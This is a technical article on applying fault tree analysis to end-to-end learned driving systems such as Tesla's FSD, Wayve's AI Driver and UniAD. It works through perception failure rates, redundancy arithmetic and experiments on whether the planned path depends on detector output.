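# Fault tree analysis for end-to-end learned driving systems that have no separate perception component

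## Fault trees and end-to-end driving systems

Fault tree analysis is a method for working out how a technical system can cause an accident, and how often. The analyst starts from one unwanted outcome and reasons backwards to the combinations of smaller failures that would produce it. Bell Telephone Laboratories developed the method in the early 1960s for the launch control system of the Minuteman missile, and engineers in aviation, nuclear power and the car industry later adopted it. The method assumes that a system has parts and that an analyst can describe how each one fails. This assumption may not hold for some driving systems now on public roads. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) and the AI Driver of the London company Wayve use learned models to turn camera images and other sensor data into a driving path. It is unclear whether these models contain a part that detects other vehicles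 and whose failures an analyst could count.

### How a fault tree works

The top event of a fault tree is the outcome being analysed, such as "the car collides with a stationary vehicle". The analyst writes its immediate causes beneath it, then the causes of those, and stops at basic events, which are failures that have their own probability or rate and need no further division. Gates connect each level to the next. An OR gate means that any one input is enough to cause the event above it, while an AND gate means that all the inputs must occur together.

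If two independent events have probabilities p and q, the chance that at least one of them happens is p + q − pq. When both are about one in 10,000, pq is about one in 100 million. When probabilities are this small, analysts ignore pq and add the probabilities at an OR gate. At an AND gate they multiply them. Failure rates per hour also add at an OR gate, but the product of two hourly rates is not an hourly rate, so at an AND gate analysts must first convert one of them to a probability, such as the chance that a backup is already out of order when the main unit fails.

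Take a car that comes up behind a stationary vehicle and has to brake. Suppose that a collision follows if the perception software misses the vehicle, if the driving computer stops working, or if both of the car's brake circuits fail, each circuit failing once in 10,000 encounters. With invented figures for the rest, the tree comes to this:

| Minimal cut set | Probability per encounter |
|---|---|
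| Perception misses the vehicle | 1 in 100,000 |
| Driving computer stops working | 1 in 10 million |
| Brake circuit A fails and brake circuit B fails | 1 in 100 million |
| Top event (sum of the rows above) | about 1 in 99,000 |

A minimal cut set is a group of basic events that together are enough to cause the top event, but would not be if any one of them were missing. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of the events in each set, then adds the products to estimate the probability of the top event. In this example about 99 per cent of the risk comes from perception, so a third brake circuit would add cost but barely reduce the risk.

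Multiplying the failure probabilities is valid only if the two brake circuits fail independently. If a single leak can drain both, and such a leak is present in one encounter in a million, the brakes contribute about a hundred times what the table shows. Common-cause failures like this are the usual reason an AND gate makes a system look safer than it is.

### Faults and functional insufficiencies

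A fault tree can include both random hardware faults and systematic faults. A random hardware fault, such as the failure of a valve or memory chip, happens at an unpredictable time, but large numbers of identical parts fail at a fairly steady rate that manufacturers can measure. Fault trees suit this kind of fault best. A systematic fault is a mistake in design, code or manufacture, such as a programming error that crashes every copy of the software whenever two messages arrive in the wrong order. It recurs whenever the same conditions do. Since there is no wear to measure, car makers guard against systematic faults mainly by following strict development practices.

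A functional insufficiency is a design limit that causes danger even though nothing has broken. A detector may work exactly as designed and still miss a grey car against a low sun. The low sun is the triggering condition, the circumstance that turns the limit into dangerous behaviour. Dai's (2025) University of Ottawa thesis, *Bayesian Validation Based Fault Tree Analysis for Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, gives hidden objects, rare scenes missing from the training data, and bad weather as examples.

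Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) cover different parts of road vehicle safety. ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when a vehicle's electronic hardware or software malfunctions. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, from functional insufficiencies or foreseeable misuse. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI in road vehicles over the whole life cycle and requires safety analysis in every phase of development, according to *HySAFE-AI* (Pitale, Frtunikj and colleagues, 2025), in which Nvidia engineers propose a way to adapt fault trees to end-to-end models.

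Fault trees are an established method under ISO 26262. As Dai points out, ISO 21448 prescribes no particular tool or quantitative method for the hazards it covers. Kou, Lyu and colleagues (2025) argue in *UniSTPA* that fault trees assume component failure and therefore cope badly with hazards that come from interactions or from an algorithm's wrong decisions. This fairly describes common practice, but a fault tree can also include events in which nothing breaks. "Perception misses a stationary car in low sun" can be such an event, provided that someone can define it so that it either happened or did not, and can estimate how often it happens. Dai built trees with events like this and found perception to be the main contributor to collision risk. For a learned driving system, the difficulty is in defining such events and estimating their frequency.

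### From separate modules to end-to-end training

For most of the history of automated driving, engineers built systems from separate components that ran in sequence. Perception software detected and located the objects around the car, prediction software estimated where they would move, planning software chose a path, and control software turned the path into steering, acceleration and braking. Alex Kendall, Wayve's chief executive, said in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* (November 2025) that when he founded the company in 2017, developers split the problem into components and largely engineered them by hand. Later versions of these systems used learned models in many of the components, especially perception.

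For a fault tree, the hand-off between the links matters more than whether a link is learned. In early systems, a programmer decided what the record of each object should contain. For a vehicle, that might be its type, its speed and whether a turn signal was on, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. A system has a perception interface if all the planner's information about the surroundings must pass through such records. An analyst can compare the records with the real street. If a car is standing in the lane but is missing from the records, perception has failed, whatever the planner does next.

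End-to-end training changes what happens at that point. Developers train a neural network by adjusting its internal numbers, often billions of them, to bring its output closer to a desired output. A calculation called the gradient gives the direction and size of each adjustment. In the older chain, developers trained the perception network separately, on images in which people had marked the vehicles, and an error was a missed or misplaced vehicle. In end-to-end training, the error is in the driving, for example the distance between the proposed path and the one a human driver took, and the gradient is calculated from that error back to the sensor inputs. The network's intermediate values only have to be useful for driving, and may or may not correspond to a description such as "car, stationary, 40 metres ahead".

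The term "end-to-end" therefore describes how a system is trained and does not specify its internal structure. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, made this point in an interview that Understanding AI quotes. Kou and colleagues distinguish two designs. A monolithic model is a single network that runs from sensors to controls and has no defined internal parts. A jointly trained modular system has named parts with explicit connections, and these parts are trained together for the driving task.

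Waymo's cars are an example of the modular design. One module fuses camera, radar and lidar data and breaks the scene into objects, a vision-language model interprets the scene as a whole, and a "world decoder" uses both outputs to determine what the car should do. Understanding AI reports that engineers who know what was in a scene can check whether the first module found it all, so an analyst can count the objects it missed. This hand-off is still looser than the old one because the decoder also uses the vision-language model's output, so an object missing from the first module's list may still influence the path. Waymo says in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that it now prefers fewer and larger models but rejects a single black box, and that a separate onboard layer checks every path the driving model proposes.

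### Tesla's change with FSD version 12

Elon Musk demonstrated version 12 of FSD in a Model S in August 2023. InsideEVs quotes him as saying that version 11 had more than 300,000 lines of C++ code, including explicit code for roundabouts, and that version 12 had "basically none of that". Customers began to receive the update in January 2024, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla FSD Version 12* (2024). Tesla's release notes, reproduced in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving* (2024), described the new software for city streets as "a single end-to-end neural network trained on millions of video clips". The change reached the whole product only at the end of September 2024, according to Fortune (2025).

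Tesla's vision system already consisted of neural networks before version 12. The 300,000 lines of code removed in that version had decided what the car should do with those networks' output. It is therefore unclear from the release notes whether the earlier perception networks remain in some form inside the new network.

Later statements describe the training more than the structure. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, as writing in October 2025 that "the gradients flow all the way from controls to sensor inputs". According to Understanding AI, he said that explicit modules had been easier to debug, but that Tesla gave them up because human values were very hard to write into code. One of his examples was the choice between driving through a puddle and briefly entering an empty oncoming lane.

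According to *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, a set of notes on his slides, seven five-megapixel cameras running at 36 frames a second produce about 1.5 billion pieces of input when 30 seconds of history is cut into patches of five by five pixels. With map, motion and sound data, Tesla rounds this to two billion. The output is two values, the next steering and the next acceleration. The same slides list interpretability and safety guarantees among the main challenges. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, written for a talk in December 2025, Kurek again described models that control the company's machines in a "pixels-to-actuation fashion".

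However, Merritt, summarising a presentation by Elluswamy, reports that Tesla can prompt the model to produce readable data as well as controls. The model would produce this data as an auxiliary output alongside its driving path, and the data need not determine that path.

### The Wayve AI Driver

Wayve has worked with learned driving models since it was founded, and its *Learned urban driving* (2019) describes an early version. A shared encoder compressed camera images into an internal representation, from which the system derived a simple motion plan. Separate decoders used the same representation to label the parts of the scene, estimate depth and track movement. These decoders were added to improve training, and the system could plan motion without their outputs. Wayve needed only 30 hours of driving data and tested the car over 35 kilometres of urban routes that were not in the training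 data.

By about 2023 Wayve was promoting its approach as "AV 2.0". Yee, in *AV 2.0, the Next Big Wayve in Self-Driving Cars*, described it for Nvidia as large, unified models that span perception, planning and control. Wayve's president, Erez Dagan, told Auto Express that older systems build a full description of the surroundings and then add a decision layer, whereas Wayve builds a single network from sensor inputs to driving actions. The description that Dagan says Wayve leaves out is, in effect, the perception interface.

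Kendall said in an interview with Sequoia Capital that Wayve trains one large base model for all its customers and then specialises it for each vehicle's sensors and chips. Cars from different manufacturers therefore run related but different models. He also said that more data alone would not be enough, and that the architecture has to be functionally safe and support a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. He called it naive to expect to build a complex intelligent machine and still be able to identify a single cause of an outcome. Fault tree analysts look for something close to that, although they also accept combinations of causes.

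More recent accounts mention internal functions without explaining them. *Wayve courts automakers with AI driving system that learns like humans* (Shirouzu, Reuters, 1 July 2026) reports that the system produces a "safety map" of the unfolding traffic situation and identifies safe paths. It does not make clear whether the chosen path depends on that map or the map merely accompanies it. Nissan plans to sell a van with Wayve's system by March 2028. Its technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, called the system the most advanced but told Reuters that it is "difficult to peer into it and see how it makes decisions".

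### What Tesla and Wayve have not published

Neither company has published a fault tree for its driving model, a failure rate for any part of it, or a description of the production network detailed enough to show which internal signals the driving path depends on. Wayve has published other safety work, such as a framework for testing the datasets behind self-driving systems, described in University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025). That framework covers the data that go into a model, not the model's internal divisions.

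The label "monolithic" thus rests on what the companies say about themselves, often to investors and customers. Understanding AI suspects that Tesla and Wayve both play down the modularity of their systems for marketing reasons, and notes that one of Wayve's own diagrams shows a "safety expert sub-system" for which no details could be found. The suspicion is reasonable, but only engineers inside the companies can check it by inspecting the models, so an outside assessor has to treat the structure as unknown until the company provides evidence.

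### With and without a supervising driver

A learned model's fault tree depends on whether a human driver supervises it. With a supervising driver, a collision requires both a wrong path from the model and a driver who fails to correct it in time, so an AND gate joins the two events. If, to use invented figures again, the model errs once in 100,000 encounters and the driver misses one error in 100, multiplication gives one collision in 10 million encounters. This understates the risk if the two events are linked. For example, a driver who has watched the car stop correctly a thousand times may well be looking elsewhere the next time. In driverless use, the factor of 100 disappears, and the model and any technical safeguards around it must prevent collisions without human help.

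Both systems are mostly used under supervision today. On 3 September 2026, Wayve and Uber launched what Wayve (2026) calls "supervised autonomous rides" in London, using electric Ford Mustang Mach-E cars with surround sensors. Drivers remain on board (Lewis, 2026, *Uber just launched the UK's first autonomous rides in London*). Mercedes-Benz will put the AI Driver into production cars within two years as driving assistance in towns and on motorways, according to Popa (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz is putting a British AI driver into its production cars*. However, Elluswamy stated in early 2026 that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin, Texas, run with no safety driver, according to the speaker profile for *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), a keynote with the same title as Kurek's talk.

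### The missing box

An engineer producing a fault tree for one of these cars will probably start with the tree from an earlier project. Much of it still applies, because the brakes, steering, power supply, cameras and computer remain separate pieces of hardware with measurable failure rates. But the box labelled "perception fails", which carried about 99 per cent of the risk in the example above, no longer matches any part of the system. Pitale and colleagues observe that the conventional answer is to draw the whole model as a single node. That node would be labelled something like "the learned model proposes a path into the stationary vehicle", which nearly repeats the top event, and the engineer would still have no number to assign to it.

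## What a perception failure rate does in a conventional fault tree

In a car built from separate modules, "perception fails" is an ordinary event in the fault tree. Ghadhab, Junges and colleagues at BMW and RWTH Aachen University drew trees of this kind in *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019). Their diagrams have separate blocks for perception, planning and control. The failure rates in these trees cover hardware faults, such as a breakdown of the computer that runs the perception software. They don't cover working software that overlooks a car, so an analyst has to define and measure that rate separately.

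### A stationary vehicle in the lane

Take again a car that comes up behind a stationary vehicle and has to brake. Suppose that the developer will accept at most one collision of this kind in 10 million hours of driving, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. A demand is an encounter in which the system must act correctly to avoid an accident, and here one comes every 100 hours on average. With invented figures throughout, the tree has three branches under an OR gate:

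| Branch | Failures per demand | Collisions per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Perception misses the vehicle | 4 in a million | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Planning does not brake for a vehicle that perception has reported | 4 in a million | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Hardware fails | (already a rate per hour) | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Top event (sum) | | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Target | | 10 × 10⁻⁸ |

The perception and planning rows multiply the failures per demand by 0.01 demands per hour. The hardware row counts every dangerous failure as a collision, which is a cautious assumption. Its rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour is also the limit Ghadhab and colleagues give for hardware in the strictest safety class of ISO 26262.

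### What the analyst can do with the rate

The perception row gives engineers a failure rate to aim for. If the planning team can reach only 6 failures per million demands, the total rises to 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ and exceeds the target, so the perception team has to get down to 3 per million to compensate. Perception accounts for 40 per cent of the target in this example. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human...*, suggest reserving between a tenth and a half of the acceptable risk for perception, though they call this an ad hoc assumption and ask for public debate about it.

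Engineers can also test perception without driving the car, by replaying old recordings through new software and comparing its output with what was on the road. This works because the output cannot change what the cameras have already recorded. If the true miss rate were 4 per million, 750,000 independent encounters would pass without a miss only about 5 per cent of the time, so a clean result on that many supports a rate of at most 4 per million with 95 per cent confidence. A single car would need 75 million hours to meet them all, more than the 30 million collision-free hours that would support the whole target directly. But ordinary cars with human drivers and the same sensors can collect the recordings, and a million of them would need 75 hours each.

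Splitting a collision target into separate limits can also reduce the amount of data needed to support it. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020) analyses a simplified car that brakes for stationary objects on a straight road. In one case, a target of one collision per million kilometres is split into limits of one object per 1,000 kilometres and one miss per 1,000 objects. If the true values are half these limits, about 26,500 kilometres of road observations and 16,000 samples of perception output give a good chance of proving both limits, with 90 per cent confidence overall. Supporting the same claim by driving the complete car would take at least 2.3 million kilometres without a collision. The saving depends on the assumption that everything after perception works, so that the car always brakes correctly once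 it has a correct distance.

A perception rate also lets an analyst take credit for redundant sensors. Two independent sensing channels that each miss 2 vehicles in 1,000 will both miss the same vehicle 4 times in a million, which is the figure in the table. Engineers can support a rate of 2 in 1,000 with fewer than 2,000 encounters per channel, while supporting 4 in a million for a single channel would take 750,000. The smaller test is attractive because, as *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) points out, the failure rate of a combined model of the surroundings has to be so low that testing it directly takes extreme effort.

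When the developer changes the planner, the recordings and perception results remain useful, and only the planning row needs new evidence. Similarly, a change to the perception component requires new evidence only in the perception row, if the perception task is defined separately from the component that performs it. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out a safety case for perception, makes this separation for tasks such as detecting and locating nearby vehicles. Engineers can then score an old and a new detector against the same correct answers.

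Finally, the division helps engineers find faults. When the car fails to brake in a test, the perception records show whether the failure belongs in the perception row or the planning row. After a few dozen such tests, the engineers know which team has more work to do.

### From perception errors to collisions

Most perception errors do not lead to a collision, so an analyst needs to convert the perception error rate into a collision rate. *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022), from Intel Labs and Mobileye, estimates the mean time between failures (MTBF), where a failure is a collision. The model multiplies the rate of perception errors by the probability that the car is in a situation where an error would cause a collision. It does this separately for each speed range and adds the results, weighted by how often cars drive at those speeds.

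For the traffic situations they used HighD, a set of 150 hours of drone recordings from German motorways. They counted a situation as potentially dangerous if the vehicle ahead was braking, or if the car behind was faster and less than five seconds from hitting it:

| Speed | Share of driving time | Share of that time in a dangerous situation |
|---|---|---|
| 80–100 km/h | 23.4% | 30.8% |
| 100–130 km/h | 64.0% | 17.6% |
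| 130–180 km/h | 12.6% | 11.5% |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives 19.9 per cent, so about one severe miss in five would lead to a collision. To reach a million hours between collisions, severe misses must stay below 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or one in 200,000 hours. The paper gives a rounded limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour, but that would allow a collision every 500,000 hours. For comparison, the authors estimate from German accident statistics that human drivers on motorways have a severe accident about once in 130,000 hours.

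They also ran the model in the other direction. For a publicly available lidar detector tested on 1.4 hours of recordings from the company Lyft, the model gave a rate of one severe collision every 0.4 hours. This rate doesn't indicate how a commercial system would perform, since that would combine several kinds of sensor, but it shows that the calculation needs only recorded data.

The model assumes that perception errors and dangerous situations are independent. This is doubtful, because heavy rain can make drivers brake and also make their cars harder to detect. The running example avoids this problem by measuring misses only on demands, but that requires recordings of many rare encounters. In addition, the HighD data come from human drivers, and an automated car may get into dangerous situations more or less often than they do.

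### Mobileye's separate targets

The model leaves out planning errors, in line with Mobileye's view that perception and driving policy, its term for deciding what to do, need different treatment. Mobileye argues that perception has a ground truth. Two people will agree on whether there is a car ahead, so anyone can count the errors. They may disagree about whether to yield at a junction, and both may have good reasons. The company therefore aims for the longest possible time between perception failures, while its target for driving policy is zero failures.

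The zero comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) published in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. RSS defines a safe distance from other road users and what the car must do when the distance becomes too short, assuming that others brake and accelerate within stated limits. The paper proves that a car that follows these rules and perceives its surroundings correctly will never be to blame for an accident.

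In the running example, entering zero in the planning row would raise the number of vehicles perception may miss from 4 to 9 per million demands. An analyst should be careful with that zero, because the proof concerns the rules, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues list software bugs among the remaining causes of accidents. The proof also concerns blame, whereas the top event counts every collision with a stationary vehicle, including one that another driver's unreasonable behaviour made unavoidable.

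In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) have since called a long time between failures critical but not sufficient, and added a requirement to eliminate unreasonable risk. Because the target of 10⁻⁷ per hour is an average, a car could meet it and still behave recklessly in some rare situation.

### Multiplying two sensing systems

Mobileye's perception target relies on redundancy. In the 2017 design, three sensing subsystems vote on whether a situation is dangerous, and the majority decides. The combined system misses a danger only if at least two of the three miss it. If each subsystem fails with probability p, a given pair fails together with probability at most cp², where c is 1 for independent subsystems and larger if they tend to fail together. There are three possible pairs, so the probability of a miss is at most 3cp². False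 alarms have the same bound, which brings the total to 6cp². For a target of 10⁻⁹ and c equal to 1, p can be as high as about 1 in 77,000. Mobileye concludes that data on the order of 10⁵ hours would be enough, instead of 10⁹.

They defend the assumption of near-independence on the grounds that different sensors have different physical weaknesses. Radar copes with bad weather but can be confused by metal objects, while cameras have the opposite strengths. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but it tends to make cameras miss objects and lidar report objects that are not there.

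Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles*, gives a simpler version with two systems, one using cameras and the other radar and lidar. Each has one safety-relevant failure per 10,000 hours. Weast multiplies the two rates of 10⁻⁴ and gets one joint failure in 100 million hours, ten times his goal of 10 million.

The units are wrong because both figures are hourly rates and Weast converts neither to a probability. Only failures that matter for safety count, so both systems must fail on the same demand. If there is one demand every 100 hours, a system that fails once in 10,000 hours fails on one demand in 100. The camera system then fails at 10⁻⁴ per hour and the other system fails on the same demand one time in 100, so the joint rate is 10⁻⁶ per hour, ten times worse than the goal. Weast's result is correct only if there is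 one demand per hour, and meeting the goal requires at least one every ten hours. A real car faces many kinds of demand besides stationary vehicles, so demands may well be that frequent, but the argument is incomplete without the demand rate.

Two smaller arithmetic errors do not affect the argument. Driving 10 million hours at 30 miles an hour covers 300 million miles, not 30 billion, and 100 million hours is 2,000 times Weast's figure for human drivers, not 10,000 times.

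Mobileye still uses this reasoning. According to its *True Redundancy* page, each channel needs tens of thousands of hours of validation data, while a car that merges its sensor data early needs hundreds of millions of hours for every software update. These figures are consistent with the targets, since it takes about 30,000 hours without a failure to support a rate of one failure per 10,000 hours, and about 300 million to support one per 100 million. BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives without constant supervision under limited conditions, also calculates safety constraints separately for each sensor channel, according to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025). It switches to a safe fallback path if the car violates two or more of these constraints.

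### Weaknesses that modular systems already had

The assumption of independence is the weakest part of this calculation. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks to recognise handwritten letters and small photographs, and measured the correlation between their errors, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that they always fail together. The correlation was above 0.7 for networks trained on the same images and still about 0.6 for networks trained on separate images. These are toy tasks, and a camera and a radar differ far more than two networks given the same picture. But in the running example, a correlation of 0.01 would raise the joint miss rate from 4 to 24 per million. Gottschalk and colleagues also calculate that proving the correlation is low enough to ignore takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

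Errors also persist over time. Low sun that hides a car in one frame is usually still there in the next, so a detector that misses a car in one frame in ten is more likely to miss it in ten consecutive frames than it would be if the errors were independent. Vaicenavicius and colleagues therefore set the chance of missing an object throughout the approach equal to the chance of missing it in the best single frame. Oboril and colleagues count each frame separately, so they entered three severe misses by their lidar detector, lasting 17 frames in total, as 17 errors. Counting three errors would have raised their estimated time between collisions from 0.4 hours to more than two. Oboril and colleagues acknowledge the problem and leave the duration of errors to later work.

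Errors also differ in importance. Weast notes that overlooking an object 50 metres off the road changes nothing, while Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that a small error can matter a great deal. In their example, a car travels at 30 metres per second towards a stopped vehicle 150 metres away. A five-metre error in the stopped vehicle's position is only about 3 per cent of the distance, but it can place the vehicle on the side of the road when it is actually in the lane and the car must start braking hard at once.

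Oboril and colleagues deal with this by counting a miss only if the car calculates that its distance is safe when it is not. This is sensible, but it makes the perception failure rate depend on how the car drives. A new planner that drives faster needs earlier detection of a stationary vehicle, so a detection that came in time for the old planner may now count as a miss. Engineers can still use the recordings, but they have to score them again.

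## Checking whether the model contains a part that can carry a failure rate

Many end-to-end systems contain something that resembles the old perception software. It produces a list of vehicles, and its developers may publish an accuracy figure for it. Before entering that figure in a fault tree, an analyst should check four conditions:

- The part's failure is definable and observable. For any encounter, people can compare the output with the real street and agree on whether the part failed.
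- The driving path depends on the part's output, with no bypass. A bypass is any other route by which information about the same vehicle can reach the planner.
- Analysts can measure the failure rate in the conditions of use, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and software version of the cars in service.
- Analysts know how the part depends on others, so that they can tell when one circumstance will make several parts fail together.

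### What a bypass does to the arithmetic

For a stationary vehicle in the lane, the probability of a collision per demand, leaving hardware aside, is

P(miss) × P(no braking | miss) + P(detection) × P(no braking | detection)

where the vertical bar means "given". The formula holds for every system that has a detector of some kind. In a car with a perception interface, P(no braking | miss) is 1, because the planner has no other information about the vehicle. Engineers can measure P(no braking | detection) separately by giving the planner invented object records. Each half of the formula then has its own test.

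With a bypass, P(no braking | miss) can be anywhere between 0 and 1. An analyst can cautiously assume 1. Measuring the true value takes a lot of data, because at 4 misses per million demands, 25 million demands produce only about 100 misses. Deleting detected vehicles from the detector's output is easier, but the results can be misleading. Low sun that hides a car from the detector probably weakens every other signal of that car too, while a deleted car is still sharp in the images. Suppose the system brakes for 90 per cent of deleted vehicles but only 10 per cent of those the detector misses. The deletion test would then give an estimate of 0.4 collisions per million demands from this cause, when the true figure is 3.6.

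The problem is worse for the planning half of the formula. If the planner also uses image features, engineers can't test it with invented object records alone. They have to supply sensor data for the whole scene, so the planner test becomes a test of nearly the whole system.

### Four candidates

UniAD (Unified Autonomous Driving) is the usual example of a jointly trained modular system. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2022) released this research model and its code with *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, calls UniAD a conceptual turning point because it organised detection, tracking, mapping and prediction around the final plan. The table compares UniAD's detector with three other candidates for a basic event.

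| Candidate | Definable failure | No bypass | Measurable rate | Known dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional detector behind a perception interface | Yes | Yes | Yes, from recordings | Partly |
| Detector inside UniAD | Yes | No | Yes, for one trained version | No |
| Auxiliary output of a monolithic model | Yes | No | Yes, but only for the output itself | No |
| Block of internal features | No | Often yes | No | No |

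The conventional detector is the best candidate for carrying a failure rate because engineers can replace it without changing anything else. *Analysis of a Modular Autonomous Driving Architecture* (2024) describes the top entry in a competition in the driving simulator CARLA. The entry's developers replaced individual modules with "privileged" versions that took the correct answer from the simulator, and compared the results. They also report that a perception error can stop the car, and that driving depended more on perception as they added rules to the planner.

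Even here, a detection error does not necessarily cause a driving failure. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) gave a rule-based planner three versions of the same 1,440 recorded traffic states: one with reference data, one with the objects a low-compute detector would report, and one with those a better detector would report. The detector affected how far the planned path strayed from the recorded one in 104 states, or about 7 per cent, and in only 30 with a simpler planner. The analyst therefore has to count only the misses that matter for the planner in use, as Oboril and colleagues do.

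### How information gets around UniAD's detector

UniAD first converts images from several cameras into bird's-eye-view features, a grid of numbers that represents the ground around the car. A tracking module uses this grid to find road users, and a mapping module uses it to find lanes. A motion module forecasts where the road users will go, and an occupancy module predicts which areas they will fill. The modules exchange "queries", each a list of numbers that represents a vehicle, a lane or the car itself. A query holds more information than a record of type, position and speed, and nobody has defined what each number means.

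The planner starts from the query for the car itself, adds the navigation command (left, right or straight on), and then reads the bird's-eye-view grid directly. Because this last step bypasses tracking, a vehicle missing from the tracking results can still influence the planned path. Finally, an optimisation step moves the path away from areas that the occupancy module predicts will be occupied.

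Hu and colleagues present this as an advantage, describing a case in which the tracking module missed some objects and the planned path was still reasonable. But it also means that a missed vehicle is not enough on its own to cause a wrong path, so the fault tree needs an AND gate that joins the miss to a second, unnamed failure. The tracking scores suggest that this is common. On nuScenes, a public set of recorded drives, UniAD's tracking recall was 46.7 per cent, yet fewer than 1 per cent of its planned paths led to a collision. The two figures are only loosely connected, but many of the missed objects were probably far away or irrelevant, so the gap does not measure how often the planner works around a miss that matters.

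The analyst should not treat the final optimisation step as an independent safeguard under an AND gate, because it relies on the occupancy module. That module uses the same grid as the tracking module, as well as the tracking module's queries, so a vehicle that is faint in the grid may be missing from the output of both.

Hu and colleagues also trained versions of the model without some of the modules:

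| Modules trained with the planner | Average path error | Average collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.131 m | 0.773% |
| Tracking, mapping, motion | 1.014 m | 0.717% |
| Tracking, mapping, motion, occupancy | 1.004 m | 0.430% |

The collision rate falls by almost half, mostly when the occupancy module is added. But each row is a different network, trained from scratch with different tasks, so the comparison shows that perception and prediction tasks help the planner learn, but not whether the finished network depends on those modules' output when it drives. The test was also open-loop, meaning the recorded car went where its human driver steered it, whatever path the model proposed.

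### Experiments on finished networks

To find out what the path depends on, researchers have to keep the network's learned weights fixed and change one part at a time. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) did this with UniAD in HUGSIM, a simulator that inserts cars into photorealistic reconstructions of real drives. The study froze UniAD's perception and swapped its planner for each of sixteen conventional ones, which used the detected objects, forecasts, predicted occupancy and road areas. Nine scored higher than UniAD's own planner, and the best raised the driving score from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100.

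In one scenario, UniAD detects a stationary car 20 metres ahead, but its learned planner keeps driving and hits the car after four seconds, while the conventional planner steers around it. Across 80 scenarios with a stationary car, UniAD's planner hit the car in 31 and the best conventional planner in 13. An analyst who had entered UniAD's rate of missed detections in the fault tree as the main cause of such collisions would have overlooked a large share of them.

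Across all 436 scenarios, UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these runs, the conventional planner completed the route. In 131, both planners hit a car, and Look could not tell which part caused the collisions because he had not repeated the runs with perfect object data. In the remaining 20, the conventional planner avoided hitting a car but did not finish the route.

Look attributes the 31 crashes to the planner. This is probably right for most of them, but the evidence is less direct than it seems. Both runs used the same perception network, but its input differed because the two cars drove at different speeds and soon had different views of the street. After one second, the car with the conventional planner was moving at 2.2 metres per second and the car with UniAD's planner at 3.5. In some of the 31 runs, the slower car may have had more time to detect the obstacle.

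*Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) also points to the planner. Replacing only UniAD's planning head, with the same training objective, raised the driving score from 40.50 to 59.44. Unmodified UniAD scored 45.12. The paper's explanation is that UniAD's head compresses all scene information into a single query. This comparison isolates the planner's effect less well than Look's does, because the new head had to be trained, while Look's planners needed only a few weights tuned.

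Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, deleted individual objects instead. They used SparseDrive, a later planner that passes its 50 most confident detections to the planning head. In 81 recorded frames containing 4,016 detected objects, they set the features of one object at a time to zero and recalculated the path. Deleting a relevant object, meaning one that could physically affect the car, changed the path by 4.6 per cent on average, compared with 0.5 per cent for an irrelevant one. The path therefore depends on the detections, and mostly on those of relevant objects. However, the most influential irrelevant object in each frame changed the path by 4.8 per cent on average, about as much as a typical relevant one.

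This is close to the test an analyst needs, but it has two shortcomings. A change of 4.6 per cent could mean that the planner had other information about the deleted vehicle, or that it needed to react little to it anyway. Guo and colleagues also calculated relevance from the detector's output, so the test excluded vehicles that the detector had missed, which are the ones that matter for the basic event.

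Some designs can be checked without an experiment. In *PARA-Drive* (Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2024), perception, prediction and planning run in parallel from the same bird's-eye-view features, and none depends on another's output. Weng and colleagues switch modules off while the car is driving, which makes the system nearly three times as fast. If engineers can switch off a detector without changing the planned path, the detector's failure cannot be a basic event for that path. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) builds on this design and keeps an object detector to improve the features during training. It drops the other perception tasks because early tests did not show that they improved driving.

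*Perception in Plan* (2025) presents another arrangement, in which perception takes place within planning. At each planning step, the model examines the areas around its candidate paths. It has no complete record of the street before planning starts, so whether a vehicle counts as missed depends on which paths were candidates.

### Planners trained without perception labels

A growing number of models have no detector. Researchers call them "perception-free", a term that *GGDriver* (2026) uses to distinguish them from models such as UniAD and SparseDrive, whose training relies on labelled objects or lanes. The term refers only to the absence of these labels in training, and the models still respond to other vehicles.

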